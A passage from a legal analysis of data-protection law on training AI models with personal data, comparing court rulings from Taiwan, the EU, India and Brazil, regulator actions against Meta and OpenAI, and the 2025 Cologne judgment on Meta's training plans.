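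The company could reply that doctors and scientists will also use the model, and that the majority accepted a very broad category of research as important. This is a fair point against the majority's reasoning, but the majority tolerated that breadth because a supervisor would examine every application. With a general model, the supervisor would have to weigh benefits that nobody can yet list. It could still check the training itself, for example which sources the developer excluded and how easily personal details can be extracted from the finished model. This would be useful, but it could not establish whether this particular use is important enough to justify compelling people to provide their data, as the justices wanted the supervisor to do.

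Opting out can also protect people less when their data trains a model than when it stays in a database. In Taiwan, the agency marks the record of a person who opts out and excludes it from the data it supplies from then on. The notes to the interim opt-out form, 健保署's *全民健康保險資料停止目的外利用申請等相關事項說明*, explain that an opt-out does not apply retroactively. This limit matters fairly little for a database, because each new study needs new access. But a developer may train a model once and let people use it for years. If a person objects the day after training, the developer must leave their data out of the next model, but the objection has no effect on the current one unless the developer can make it unlearn the data.

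Tsai's question about where "before" ends matters in practice here, because the only opt-out that fully works for pretraining is one that people exercise before training starts. Such an opt-out is a form of control before use in which silence permits the reuse. The pause in the Taiwanese Act is a better precedent for this than the opt-out holding. A developer could announce its sources, wait for objections, remove the objectors' data and only then begin training.

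The social network company in example (b) offers an objection form, so the woman has some chance to keep her posts out, but no independent body examines the company's plan before training begins. Her claim is weaker than a patient's because she chose to publish. But the justices based their standard of review on how revealing the data are. On that reasoning, her brother's illness would deserve strict protection, and he would have his own right to stop the use because the data describe him. He could use the form only if he knew about her post, and the company would have to find him in text that may not name him.

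Example (a) fails under the judgment as it stands. The patients cannot opt out, no independent body has reviewed the transfer, and training a general model is not health research. If the developer is a commercial company, the Act also excludes it.

The Act seems to allow a different plan, in which a university hospital trains a model to detect disease, an ethics committee has approved the project, and the agency leaves out everyone who has opted out. But the agency makes researchers work at a designated place and lets them take away only aggregate data or statistical results. A model's parameters might count as statistical results, but the model may also have memorised some of the records, so the agency would have to decide whether the hospital may take it off the premises. Under the justices' definition, what the model has memorised remains personal data if any method can trace it back to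 a patient, however difficult that is.

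## The view that a law must fix purposes and limits before bulk data are reused

Taiwan's justices all agreed on only one point, that a statute must specify who may use the data and for what. Supporters of the third position would require such a statute, with time limits added, before any bulk reuse of personal data, even reuse with an opt-out. They draw on rulings from the EU, India and Brazil, in which judges generally accepted the rules' aim but objected that the rules did not limit the use of the data enough.

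### Phone records and passenger lists

Phone companies record who called whom so that they can connect and bill the calls. EU law required them to erase or anonymise these records once they no longer needed them. A 2006 directive instead required phone and internet providers to keep the records for between six months and two years, so that national authorities could use them against serious crime. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland challenged the scheme in Ireland, and a provincial government and more than 11,000 people challenged it in Austria. Both national courts referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

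In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU treated the storage of communications records and the authorities' access to them as two separate interferences. The records could reveal people's habits, movements and friendships, and people who never learn when their data are used may feel constantly watched. Because the interference was so serious, the court reviewed the Data Retention Directive strictly. It accepted the directive's aim, since fighting serious crime serves the public. It also found the directive suitable, since the records help investigators even if some criminals communicate in ways the directive did not cover.

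The CJEU declared the directive invalid because its rules did not keep the interference to what was "strictly necessary". The court reached this conclusion without naming a milder measure. The directive covered practically the whole European population, including people without even a remote link to crime. For access and later use, it referred only to "serious crime" as each country defined it, and it did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand. Providers had to keep every type of record for at least six months, however little use it might be, and did not have to destroy the data irreversibly afterwards. The judges held that even an aim as important as fighting organised crime does not by itself make such a measure necessary.

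Eight years later the CJEU ruled on airline passenger records. *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* describes how automated systems came to use data that airlines had collected for commercial reasons to pick out "risky" travellers. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send the records to a national unit, whose software compares them with databases and preset criteria, and staff review every match. Belgium extended the scheme to trains and coaches and let its intelligence services and border authorities use the records, and a Belgian human rights organisation sued.

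In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive on airline passenger records, but only by reading its open wording narrowly. The court found that a broader reading would go beyond what was strictly necessary, as did several of Belgium's additions. It treated the directive's list of purposes, terrorism and serious crime, as exhaustive, so Belgium could not add general monitoring by its intelligence services. Belgium also could not keep the records in a single database that served other purposes, because officials might then use them for those purposes. The directive let the units compare passengers against "relevant databases", which could mean almost any database. The judges feared that this would allow data mining and produce detailed profiles of people merely because they intended to fly, so they limited the comparison to databases of people and objects that the authorities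 were already looking for.

They also rejected storing all passengers' data for five years. According to eucrim's *Spotlight CJEU*, authorities must normally delete a passenger's data after six months unless they have found a connection to terrorism or serious crime. In EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), campaigners still regretted that the directive had survived. The CJEU had accepted bulk collection as long as the rules limited what happened to the data afterwards.

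The judges also explained why the units may not use self-learning systems. They read the directive's reference to "pre-determined" criteria as excluding AI that can change its criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. They added that such systems are opaque, so staff might be unable to find out why the program had flagged a passenger, which would make their individual review pointless. The passenger might also be unable to show a court that the result was discriminatory, and so would lose an effective remedy.

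### "Any purpose" and no stated purpose

India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, in a case brought by the retired judge K. S. Puttaswamy. Under the lead opinion, a restriction on privacy needs a basis in law, a legitimate state aim and means proportionate to that aim. The opinion also said that data the state has collected must not be used "unauthorisedly for extraneous purposes". A year later the court applied these standards to Aadhaar, an identity number that is linked to a person's photograph, fingerprints and iris scans and is required to claim many welfare benefits.

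In the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), the majority first considered whether the scheme had a basis in law, then applied the same four steps as European courts. It upheld most of the Aadhaar Act. The scheme helped poor people prove their identity and receive the benefits they were entitled to, and the majority considered the intrusion small. The authority that runs Aadhaar confirms a person's identity without learning where or why someone requested the check, and nobody may merge the separate sets of records.

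Section 57 of the Act undid much of this restraint. It let the state, or any company or person, use the number to establish someone's identity "for any purpose", under either a law or a contract. The government replied that the section merely gave cardholders an extra option. The majority found that part of the section failed the proportionality test, mostly because it did not meet the preliminary requirement of a law. It narrowed "any purpose" to purposes that a law authorises and that courts can review. It removed contracts as a basis for using the number, because a contract is not a law. It also barred private firms from using the system under such contracts, which would have enabled the "commercial exploitation" of people's biometric and demographic data. Cardholders may still choose to show the card as proof of identity.

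In the same judgment, the majority held that a rule freezing bank accounts not linked to Aadhaar had a legal basis but was disproportionate. It also cut the storage period for authentication records from five years to six months, the same two periods that later appeared in the CJEU's passenger case.

Brazil's case concerned a reuse the government had barely described. In April 2020 a provisional measure, a presidential decree with the force of law, ordered phone companies to give the national statistics agency, IBGE, the names, numbers and addresses of all their customers. The agency wanted to replace its face-to-face interviews with phone calls during the pandemic. The bar association and several political parties sued within days. The cases are known by the number of the first, ADI 6387.

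Furtado and Bezerra (2023), in *A (in)constitucionalidade da Medida Provisória nº 954/2020 no julgamento da ADI 6387*, set out both sides' arguments. The government argued that the agency needed addresses to draw a sample from every region, and that its staff had to keep the data secret, so the duty of secrecy would pass to the agency with the data. The agency added that phone books used to print the same details. The bar association objected that the agency could work from a sample instead of the details of all 226 million customers. Data Privacy Brasil (2020), a research association that intervened in the case, noted that the survey covered just over 200,000 households a quarter. The agency would have received the details of about a thousand customers for every household it interviewed.

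Justice Rosa Weber suspended the measure a week after its publication. She objected that it did not define the subject, purpose or scope of the statistics, or explain why the agency needed the data and how it would handle them. Without that information she could not judge whether the measure was suitable or necessary, so it failed both tests. She also found no safeguards against leaks. Brazil's general data protection law was not yet in force, so it would have been hard to hold anyone responsible for a leak. The full court confirmed the suspension. Mendes and Fonseca (2020), in *STF reconhece direito fundamental à proteção de dados*, treat that decision as the recognition of a fundamental right to data protection.

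The 2020 order was interim and did not end data sharing in Brazil. According to the summary by Vilbert (2022) in *Informativos Estratégicos STF Nº 1068*, the court accepted sharing that meets certain criteria in a 2022 case about transfers between federal agencies. But the 2020 order weakens the comparison between pretraining and official statistics that defenders of pretraining can draw from the German census judgment. In Brazil, an actual statistics agency with a legal duty of secrecy lost because nobody had written down which statistics it would produce.

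### Why general training looks open-ended

Supporters of this view argue by analogy, since none of these cases involved a general model. A developer that gives its purpose as "training a general model" has said what it will do with the data but not how the model will be used. Those later uses could fairly be described as "any purpose." The CJEU found that even "serious crime," a much narrower phrase, left too much open. The comparison also extends to the other limits that the judges looked for.

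| Limit | A rule that lacked it | Pretraining a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Phone records of practically everyone in Europe | Anyone who appears on a crawled page |
| Which uses | "Any purpose" in India; undefined statistics in Brazil | Whatever tasks users find for the model |
| Who gets access | National authorities, without prior review | Any customer, or anyone who downloads a published model |
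| How long | Five years for every airline passenger | As long as anyone keeps a copy |

Any law permitting the reuse would itself have to state the limits. FRA's *CJEU Case C-817/19*, a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency, includes the rule that the act permitting an interference must define its scope. A list of valuable uses would not be enough, because the CJEU required limits even for the fight against organised crime.

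The judges soften this demand in the same paragraph by accepting wording open enough to adapt to new circumstances. A law on pretraining would not have to predict every use of a model. It could specify which sources developers must leave out, how long they may keep the corpus, how they must test whether personal details can be extracted, and who checks the results. A clause that only recognised AI training as a legitimate interest would fall well short of that. If the Digital Omnibus becomes law with little more than such a clause and a right to object, critics could cite *Digital Rights Ireland* against it, because a right to object lets some people opt out but does not limit what happens to everyone else's data.

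The passage on self-learning systems supports this view less strongly. The judges were interpreting one word in one directive, and they were concerned with software that selects people for police attention. Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters automatically, but developers normally fix them before release, so they do not change as a chatbot answers. The point about opacity applies better to general AI models. Someone whom a model describes falsely may have as much trouble finding out why as a passenger whom the software flagged by mistake. This supports controls on how people use models, but it does not show that training one is unlawful.

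### State power over identified people

The main reply is that each case concerned a state exercising power over people it could identify. Investigators wanted the phone records to learn who had called whom, the passenger units choose travellers for further checks, Aadhaar exists to establish people's identity, and the Brazilian agency wanted phone numbers to call people. The courts' remedies fit those situations. It makes sense to require a link between a passenger and a crime, but pretraining has no equivalent of a suspect. Requiring an authorising law also suits the state better than a company, which already has to comply with the GDPR.

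Much of this is right, especially about how serious the interference is, but it does not show that there is no interference. The CJEU has repeatedly held that passing personal data to a third party interferes with privacy, whether or not the data are sensitive or anyone suffers inconvenience. The description also fits some of the cases poorly. The Brazilian agency was not investigating anyone, and Justice Weber worried about leaks and undefined uses. In India, the majority struck out private firms' access to Aadhaar because of what the firms might do with the data, and the police were not involved.

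The cases do share an element of compulsion. The state ordered companies to keep or hand over their customers' records, or required people to give their fingerprints to receive a benefit. People could not reasonably avoid the collection, so the law had to protect them against later uses. Compulsion is a better dividing line than whether a body is public or private, and the two examples fall on opposite sides of it.

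As with the German rulings, much depends on what the finished model retains. If it can reproduce what it learned about people, each new use of the model may also be a new use of their data, and the comparison with section 57 is close. If it cannot, the law need only regulate the training.

### The two examples

The insurer's transfer in example (a) would fail under all these rulings unless a statute authorised it. Its patients had no choice about the collection, and the developer could use the resulting model for anything. A contractual promise by the developer not to re-identify patients would not help, because the Indian majority refused to accept a contract in place of a law. In Brazil, even the recipient's legal duty of secrecy was not enough, and a private developer may have no such duty.

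The insurer could cite a passage in the 2017 Indian ruling that allows the state to analyse hospital records during a malaria or dengue epidemic if it preserves patients' anonymity. The Supreme Court of India quoted the passage again in 2018. But it concerns a particular public health task, and the insurer's files are only de-identified. A legislature could authorise a model that detects disease if the law named the types of record, required an outside body to approve each transfer and set a date for deleting the files. Such a law could hardly cover a general model unless tests showed that nobody could extract patients' data from it.

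In example (b) nobody forced the woman to post, and no state will receive her data. Supporters therefore have to extend to a private company a rule that judges developed for the state. Their best authority is the Indian ruling on section 57, which concerned private firms and contracts. But the majority in that case was protecting data that people had given the state to receive welfare, and it left them free to offer their number to others. The company would say that the woman did much the same when she published her posts. The CJEU's rulings on Meta bear more directly on her case because they concern a private platform.

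Her brother has a better claim because, like the people whose phone records the 2006 directive covered, he had no say in the matter. A rule requiring developers to filter out health details about people other than the author would protect him even if he never learned of the post, though no filter would catch everything.

A court can also supply such a rule. In the passenger case, the CJEU read limits into a vague provision instead of striking it down. A court could treat Article 6(1)(f) the same way, allowing a company to train on posts only if it excluded certain kinds of data and deleted the corpus after a fixed period. This counts against the strict form of the view, which holds that all bulk reuse must wait for a new law. But a court would have no comparable provision to narrow for compelled data such as the insurer's files, because the insurer cannot rely on Article 6(1)(f).

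## The view that training on personal data needs consent

Supporters of the fourth position think that limits on training are not enough and that the company in example (b) must ask the woman before it trains on her posts.

The position took shape in a dispute with Meta, which told European users in 2024 that it would train AI on their content from 26 June unless they objected. noyb, founded by the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems, complained to regulators in eleven countries. It argued that Meta had no interest strong enough to override its users' rights, that "artificial intelligence technology" is a technical means and not a purpose, and that Meta had offered an opt-out where the law requires an opt-in. Schrems called it "completely absurd" to shift the responsibility to users, according to The Irish Times' *Meta gets 11 EU complaints over use of personal data to train* (2024). Consumer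 groups joined the dispute, and the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked a court to stop Meta, but the court refused in the 2025 Cologne judgment.

### Meta v Bundeskartellamt

The ruling that supporters cite most often is about advertising. Meta collected data on Facebook users' activity on its other services and on outside websites and apps, and linked it to their accounts. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objected in 2019 that users had not validly consented. Meta sued, and a German court asked the CJEU when the GDPR allows such processing without consent.

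In July 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions under Article 6(1)(f), all of which a company must meet:

- **Interest.** The company must pursue a legitimate interest and tell people what it is when it collects their data.
- **Necessity.** The usual necessity test applies, and the judges linked it to data minimisation, the rule that a controller may use only the data its purpose requires.
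- **Balance.** People's rights and interests must not outweigh the company's interest. Courts consider the scale of the processing, its effect on people and whether they could reasonably expect it.

The judges added that courts must interpret every exception to consent narrowly. They then went through the purposes that the German court had listed.

| Purpose | The CJEU's answer |
|---|---|
| Personalised advertising | Users' rights override it unless they consent |
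| Network security | A legitimate interest, but the German court had to check whether Meta needed data from outside Facebook |
| Product improvement | Possibly a legitimate interest, but "doubtful" whether it could override users' rights |
| Sharing data with the police | Not a legitimate interest for a private company, though a legal duty could justify it |
| Research for social good | No ruling, because the German court had not explained the point |

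The CJEU ruled that advertising did not justify a social network's use of personal data without consent, even though it pays for the free service, because users cannot reasonably expect that use. Supporters of a consent requirement say that people expected AI training even less. In its *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training*, the Norwegian Consumer Council remarked that few people could have expected photos of their children, parties and holidays to train AI models. In a letter to Meta, the council (2025) cited the ruling and called the company's claim to an overriding interest "highly questionable".

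Of the five purposes, training a general model most resembles product improvement. This gives supporters of a consent requirement a good argument, but the ruling does not settle the question. The judges expressed doubt about processing that combined data from across the web with a named account, and they stressed that such tracking can make people feel continuously watched. Training on public posts does not track people from site to site. The judges also left the final assessment to the German court.

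The argument from expectations also weakens over time. Nobody who posted in 2010 expected to help train a chatbot, but someone who posts today, after Meta's announcements, may well expect it. Tsakiliotis distrusts expectations as a criterion because people come to accept whatever the dominant companies do, so a company could create the expectation that it later relies on.

Tsakiliotis puts more weight on necessity, and argues that training without asking is unnecessary when a company is already in contact with the people concerned. Asking them is less intrusive and, in Tsakiliotis's view, equally effective. The argument draws on another CJEU ruling, of October 2024, on a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors. The judges pointed out that the association could have asked its members first.

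A company could reply that asking for consent is not equally effective, because many users would ignore the request and the company would have fewer posts to train on. That is probably true. But the lost posts would belong to people who did not agree, and the dispute is about whether the company may use those posts. The necessity step alone cannot settle this, so a court would still have to weigh the value of the extra posts against the users' interest in deciding for themselves.

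### Schrems v Meta

In February 2019 Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion in Vienna while criticising Facebook's use of personal data. He had never stated it on his Facebook profile, but he had received advertisements aimed at gay men. He sued Meta in Austria, and the Austrian Supreme Court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

In *Case C-446/21, Schrems* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that data minimisation prohibits a social network from combining and analysing all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. It also ruled that Schrems's statement on the panel about his sexual orientation did not allow Meta to process other data on the subject that it had obtained from partner websites and apps. According to noyb, his lawyer, Katharina Raabe-Stuppnig,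 had warned that people would be afraid to criticise unlawful processing in public if they lost their protection by doing so.

In *The legal bases for processing of non-sensitive and sensitive data*, a note to the EU's data protection board, the law professor Douwe Korff (2024) applied both parts to AI. He argued that scraping the web over long periods to train commercial models breaks the GDPR unless the developer clearly limits the time covered and the data collected. This extension is reasonable, since data minimisation applies to every purpose. But it supports limits on the data used, not a consent requirement. A company that trained only on adults' public posts from certain years, and left out some kinds of data, could claim to have complied.

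Korff's second extension is weaker. It holds that people's openness about a sensitive matter gives nobody a licence to train a model on it. But the judges protected *other* data about Schrems, and accepted that he might have "manifestly made public" the statement itself. The ban in Article 9 does not cover statements made public in this way. A developer would still need a basis under Article 6 to use them, so the legitimate-interest test applies again.

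### Sensitive data in a mixed corpus

The supporters' third argument concerns special-category data, for which a legitimate interest is not enough. In the Bundeskartellamt case the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the Article 9 ban, unless an exception applies. It does not matter whether the information is correct, whether the company was looking for it, or whether it concerns the user or somebody else.

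Korff argues that a web scrape almost always falls under this rule, because it is practically impossible not to catch someone's illness, religion or politics. Filtering the data before training does not help, since collecting them is already a form of processing. Software can also infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. For commercial developers this leaves explicit consent or data that people have manifestly made public. (Korff also lists necessity for a contract, but Article 9 contains no general exception of that kind.)

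The exception for published data covers only what people publish about themselves, and the CJEU requires that they clearly chose to show it to an unlimited number of people. On a social network, users must have made that choice in their settings "with full knowledge of the facts". Tsakiliotis doubts that software could check for such a choice for each item in a scraped corpus, and concludes that legitimate interest generally does not provide a legal basis for scraping sensitive data.

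This is the supporters' strongest argument on the wording of the rulings, but read literally, the rule would also outlaw search engines, which routinely copy pages about people's health. The CJEU avoided that result in 2019 by holding that the ban applies to a search engine only within its responsibilities and capabilities, in practice when someone asks it to remove a link. Developers can ask for similar treatment, although the comparison is imperfect because removing a page from a trained model is much harder than removing a link.

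### What regulators obtained

Several regulators have stopped training or fined a developer. Their decisions support consent less than the headlines suggested.

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, temporarily banned ChatGPT after a bug in March 2023 showed some users the titles of other people's chats. One of its objections was that OpenAI had no legal basis for training. On 11 April the regulator agreed to suspend the ban on nine conditions, which it lists in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). OpenAI had to explain its training to users and non-users, give both a way to object, and stop citing its contract with users as a basis for training. The regulator let OpenAI rely on either consent or legitimate interest instead, and OpenAI chose legitimate interest.

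In November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for several breaches. On training, it found that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified any legal basis before starting, but it did not find that the basis had to be consent.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision, including the fine, on a point of jurisdiction. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, and the judge held that the Italian regulator should then have handed over the pending case. The judge decided only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to take up the remaining questions, including the legal basis for training.

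Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that this was the only final decision by any European regulator on the launch of ChatGPT. It gives more credit to informal pressure. The Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its training plans in June 2024, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, a better objection form and de-identified data. In August 2024 the same regulator went to the Irish High Court over the training of xAI's chatbot, Grok, on public posts from the social network X. X agreed to permanently stop using EU users' posts, so the court did not have to rule on the legal basis.

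Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, also began by rejecting a company's legal basis and later settled for information and an opt-out. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on its Brazilian users' data, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day of delay. It considered legitimate interest an unsuitable basis, partly because posts can contain sensitive data, and criticised Meta's unclear notices, the obstacles to objecting and the use of children's data. It lifted the suspension on 30 August after Meta presented a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler objection form that people without an account could also use, and leave out the data of under-18s for the time being.

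### Asking everyone in a web corpus

Developers reply that they can't ask everyone for consent, because a web crawl contains the names of a vast number of people who have no relationship with them. Trying would require them to identify each person and find an address for them, which would intrude on people's privacy far more than the training does. The GDPR doesn't require a controller to collect extra data solely to identify people so that it can comply. Tsakiliotis also reports Philipp Hacker's argument that reusing existing data saves the cost of asking again without much harm to the people concerned, and other scholars' argument that people are tired of consent requests.

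Tsakiliotis rejects both arguments, partly because opaque data collection helped to cause the fatigue, but accepts that asking everyone on the web is economically impossible. Tsakiliotis therefore keeps a limited role for the legitimate-interest test, which would cover public data from third parties as long as the developer processes no special-category data. A company that collected the data directly from people must get their consent, even if the data are also public. Oddly, a social network would then need its members' consent to train on their posts, while an unrelated developer that scraped the same posts might not.

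Developers who scrape data from people they have no relationship with have less of an advantage than it seems, because Tsakiliotis's condition is so hard to meet. If Korff is right that a scrape always catches sensitive data, that condition permits almost no use of web data. Korff argues that being unable to ask people for consent is no excuse, and that developers must collect far less. The noyb complaints against Meta avoid this problem because Meta can ask its users for consent the next time they open the app.

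The view that training on personal data needs consent is strongest against platforms that train on their own members' data. Its strength against web crawls depends almost entirely on how literally courts read the rule on mixed data.

### Patients, a user and her brother

In example (a), the insurer could ask for consent, because it knows every patient's name and address and could write to them before it de-identifies the files. Because the files contain diagnoses, consent would have to be explicit. It would also have to be freely given, which is difficult when a public body asks people who cannot leave the scheme. At the very least, a refusal must not affect anyone's treatment or cover. Korff's argument concerns commercial developers, and Article 9 also allows a statute to authorise the use of health data for research or public health. The insurer therefore needs either the patients' consent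 or a suitable law, and in the example it has neither.

In example (b), the company would have to ask the woman and let her refuse without losing her account. The CJEU added in the Bundeskartellamt case that a platform may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent service without the extra processing. A dominant platform can obtain valid consent, but it has to prove that users gave it freely. The company must also state in its request what the data are for, and "to develop AI" may be too vague.

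If she agrees, her consent covers what she posted about her own holidays and politics. She cannot consent for her brother, and the exception for published data does not cover what she wrote about him. The company would have to find that post and leave it out, or find him and ask for his consent. Nearly everyone who uses a social network writes about other people, and some of those posts concern their health, religion or sexuality. On a strict reading of the rule on mixed data, the company could not lawfully train on its members' posts even if every member consented.

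## The view that training on public posts passes the balance

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI models on its users' public posts. The judges cited many of the same CJEU rulings as supporters of a consent requirement do, but concluded that a company's interest can prevail if it takes enough precautions. They relied heavily on an opinion that the EU's data protection regulators had adopted five months earlier.

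### The regulators' opinion

Meta runs its European business from Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is its lead regulator. Meta told the regulator about its training plans in March 2024. That September, the regulator asked the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators, for a common position on AI models. The board responded with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which explains how a regulator should examine a particular model and neither approves nor forbids training in general.

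The board applied the three conditions that the CJEU reads into Article 6(1)(f). First, the developer's interest must be lawful, clearly described and real, not speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, so few developers will fail this condition. Second, the processing must be necessary, so regulators ask whether it serves the interest and whether a less intrusive way exists. If the developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is unnecessary. Regulators should also look closely at the amount of data.

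The board discusses the balance at greater length than any other step. Regulators consider how revealing the data are, how many people the data concern, whether any of them are children, and what the developer and others might later do with the model. Large-scale collection can itself do harm, because people who feel watched may censor themselves. Benefits to the people concerned count in the developer's favour. The board also treats people's reasonable expectations as key. These depend on whether the data were public, how the person is connected to the developer and whether the person knows the data are online. Mentioning AI in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to create such an expectation.

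If people's interests seem to outweigh the developer's, the developer can add safeguards to change the result. These count only if they go beyond what the GDPR requires. A developer could replace names and email addresses with invented ones, or wait after collecting the data before training on them so that people have time to object. It could let people opt out without giving reasons, which is more than Article 21 guarantees, and let them report that a model has reproduced their data. A developer that scrapes the web could skip sites that refuse crawlers or deal with sensitive subjects, and keep a list of people who have opted out.

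The Irish regulator had also asked whether a finished model still contains personal data. If it does not, the GDPR stops applying to the model once training ends. Hamburg's regulator had said in July 2024 that language models do not contain personal data, but the board rejected this as a general rule. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, so a model that anybody can download needs more testing than one that only a firm's employees can reach. A model that passes tests against known attacks has been shown to resist only those attacks. A model built to reproduce personal data from its training,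 such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, is never anonymous.

The board then said that regulators may fine developers who train models unlawfully or order them to erase part of the data. Where partial erasure is impossible and the measure is proportionate, regulators may order them to erase the whole dataset or the model. If the model still contains personal data, a company that deploys it must check whether the developer broke the law, especially if a court or regulator has already found a breach. If the model is truly anonymous, however, the developer may keep using it despite the unlawful training, although the regulator can still act against the training itself.

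In its opinion, the board did not analyse the compatibility test in Article 6(4), and on special-category data it only recalled the CJEU's strict rulings. A court that followed the opinion closely would still have to work out both issues for itself.

### What Meta planned and what the Irish regulator obtained

After the opinion, Meta gave the Irish regulator a revised plan. The regulator collected comments from its counterparts in other countries and made further recommendations, and Meta added safeguards in response. On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would train on public content that adult users had shared on Facebook and Instagram since they opened their accounts, including posts, comments, reviews, profile pictures, photos, videos and audio. It would also use people's conversations with its AI features. Training was to start on 27 May.

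Users received emails and in-app notices and had about six weeks to object before training began. They could also keep their posts out of training by making them non-public. Meta committed to de-identifying names, email and postal addresses, phone numbers, bank and card numbers, vehicle registrations and similar identifiers before training, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. Faces in photos stayed visible. Nobody in the case disputed that the data remained personal.

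The Irish regulator chose not to prohibit the plan but never formally approved it. It told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether the safeguards were effective and adequate. On 21 May, the night before the court hearing in Cologne, it published a one-page press release about the improvements it had obtained. Pesch (2025), a law professor, criticised the judges in *AI hot mess* for giving this page too much weight, since it did not mention any provision of the GDPR. Two people who attended the hearing told Pesch that the judges had said they would probably have to agree with the regulator.

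The Irish regulator's position is weak support for a finding that the risks are small. As the judges described it, the regulator would not prohibit the training for now and would watch the consequences closely, which is a decision to wait for evidence. National courts do have a reason to avoid contradicting the lead regulator, because the GDPR is supposed to mean the same everywhere in the EU.

### A legal basis, an aim and a necessary means

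The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction on 12 May, and the court heard the case on 22 May and ruled the next day. The judges first considered which legal basis could cover the training. They said that Article 6(4), the compatibility test for reuse that some writers point to, does not supply a legal basis of its own, and that Meta had not relied on it anyway. The training therefore had to be justified under Article 6(1)(f).

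Companies therefore cannot skip the legitimate-interest test by arguing that training is compatible with the original purpose. But a reuse can have a legal basis and still be incompatible with that purpose, and the judges never examined whether training on holiday photos is compatible with the reason people shared them. They listed purpose limitation among other duties that the association had not focused on, and remarked that developers could often still comply with such duties once the model was in operation. This is hard to follow for purpose limitation, because the purpose changes when training starts. The judgment is therefore poor authority on repurposing, even though it concerns one of the largest cases of it.

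Meta easily met the first condition. It described an assistant, adapted to regional customs, that could answer questions in chats, help plan a holiday, draft texts, and generate images and audio. The judges found this interest specific enough, and real because training was about to begin. They accepted that a purely commercial interest could qualify.

On necessity, the association argued that Meta could use milder means by training on anonymised data, on synthetic data or only on people's conversations with its AI. It also argued that Meta had not shown that it needed each post. The judges saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, they accepted Meta's argument that the alternatives would lead to an "inferior product". They also declined to set requirements that no developer could meet, since the EDPB had accepted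 that Article 6(1)(f) can cover training. Scraping other websites would be more intrusive, because Meta's safeguards would not work there, and it would not supply the regional content that Meta wanted.

The necessity test rules out very little if courts judge it by the quality of the company's own product. A developer that aims to build the best possible model for European users will always need more European data, so any milder method that reduces quality fails the test. The Cologne judges applied the usual formula, since the EDPB's opinion also asks for alternatives that work "just as effectively", but they let Meta decide how good the result had to be. A footnote in the opinion points to a stricter approach. It quotes an adviser to the CJEU, who argued in a 2008 case about a register of foreigners that a milder system need not be the most effective one, as long as it performs adequately.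 On that approach, the judges would have had to ask how good a regional assistant needs to be, and whether Meta could build an adequate one from fewer posts or less personal data.

The judges would also have needed better evidence. In Pesch's view, probably nobody, including Meta, knew whether the posts would improve its Llama models much. German courts decide urgent applications on what is more likely than not, and the judges thought it at least that likely that Meta could not adapt its AI to the region without the posts. For some facts they relied on statements by a Meta product manager, which they called affirmations in lieu of an oath. Pesch reports that the statements did not meet the formal requirements for these. Pesch accepts that the judges could use informal statements, but thinks they should have explained why they trusted them.

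The people who spoke to Pesch also said that the judges had suggested waiting two or three months or starting with the data of only one of the two platforms, and that Meta rejected both and called the second impossible. These suggestions came up in a dispute about competition law, but starting with one platform is also the kind of milder means that a court should consider under necessity. One of the association's alternatives, training only on conversations with a chatbot, was less convincing as a milder means because such conversations are often more private than public posts.

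### How the judges weighed the interests

The judges accepted that training interferes with people's rights. A model can retain and reproduce personal data, its workings are hard to explain, an unpredictable number of people will use it, and data are difficult to delete from it later. They weighed this against the fact that the posts were already public and searchable, so disclosure would not normally have new social or professional consequences for people. They also thought that a detail appearing only once in a huge corpus is likely to get lost.

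They then distinguished between groups of data, and reached the same result for each group for different reasons.

| Data | Could people expect the training? | Why Meta's interest was not outweighed |
|---|---|---|
| A user's own posts since 26 June 2024 | Yes, because Meta had announced its plan | Users posted voluntarily, in public, knowing what might happen |
| A user's own older posts | No | Users can object or make the posts non-public, and Meta's interest is very important |
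| Posts about someone else | The judges did not rely on this | The safeguards keep the intrusion fairly low, and specific harm is unlikely |

The judges held that AI companies' habit of scraping the web could not shape what people reasonably expect, because the habit may itself be abusive. They also held that people who let Meta improve its products could not foresee that it would develop a separate model that anyone can use. This partly addresses Tsakiliotis's worry that dominant companies create the expectations on which they later rely. However, the judges accepted that Meta's announcement of June 2024 was enough for users to expect training on anything they posted afterwards, even though Meta postponed the plan within weeks. The Hamburg regulator would have set the cutoff at 27 May 2025, the day training began.

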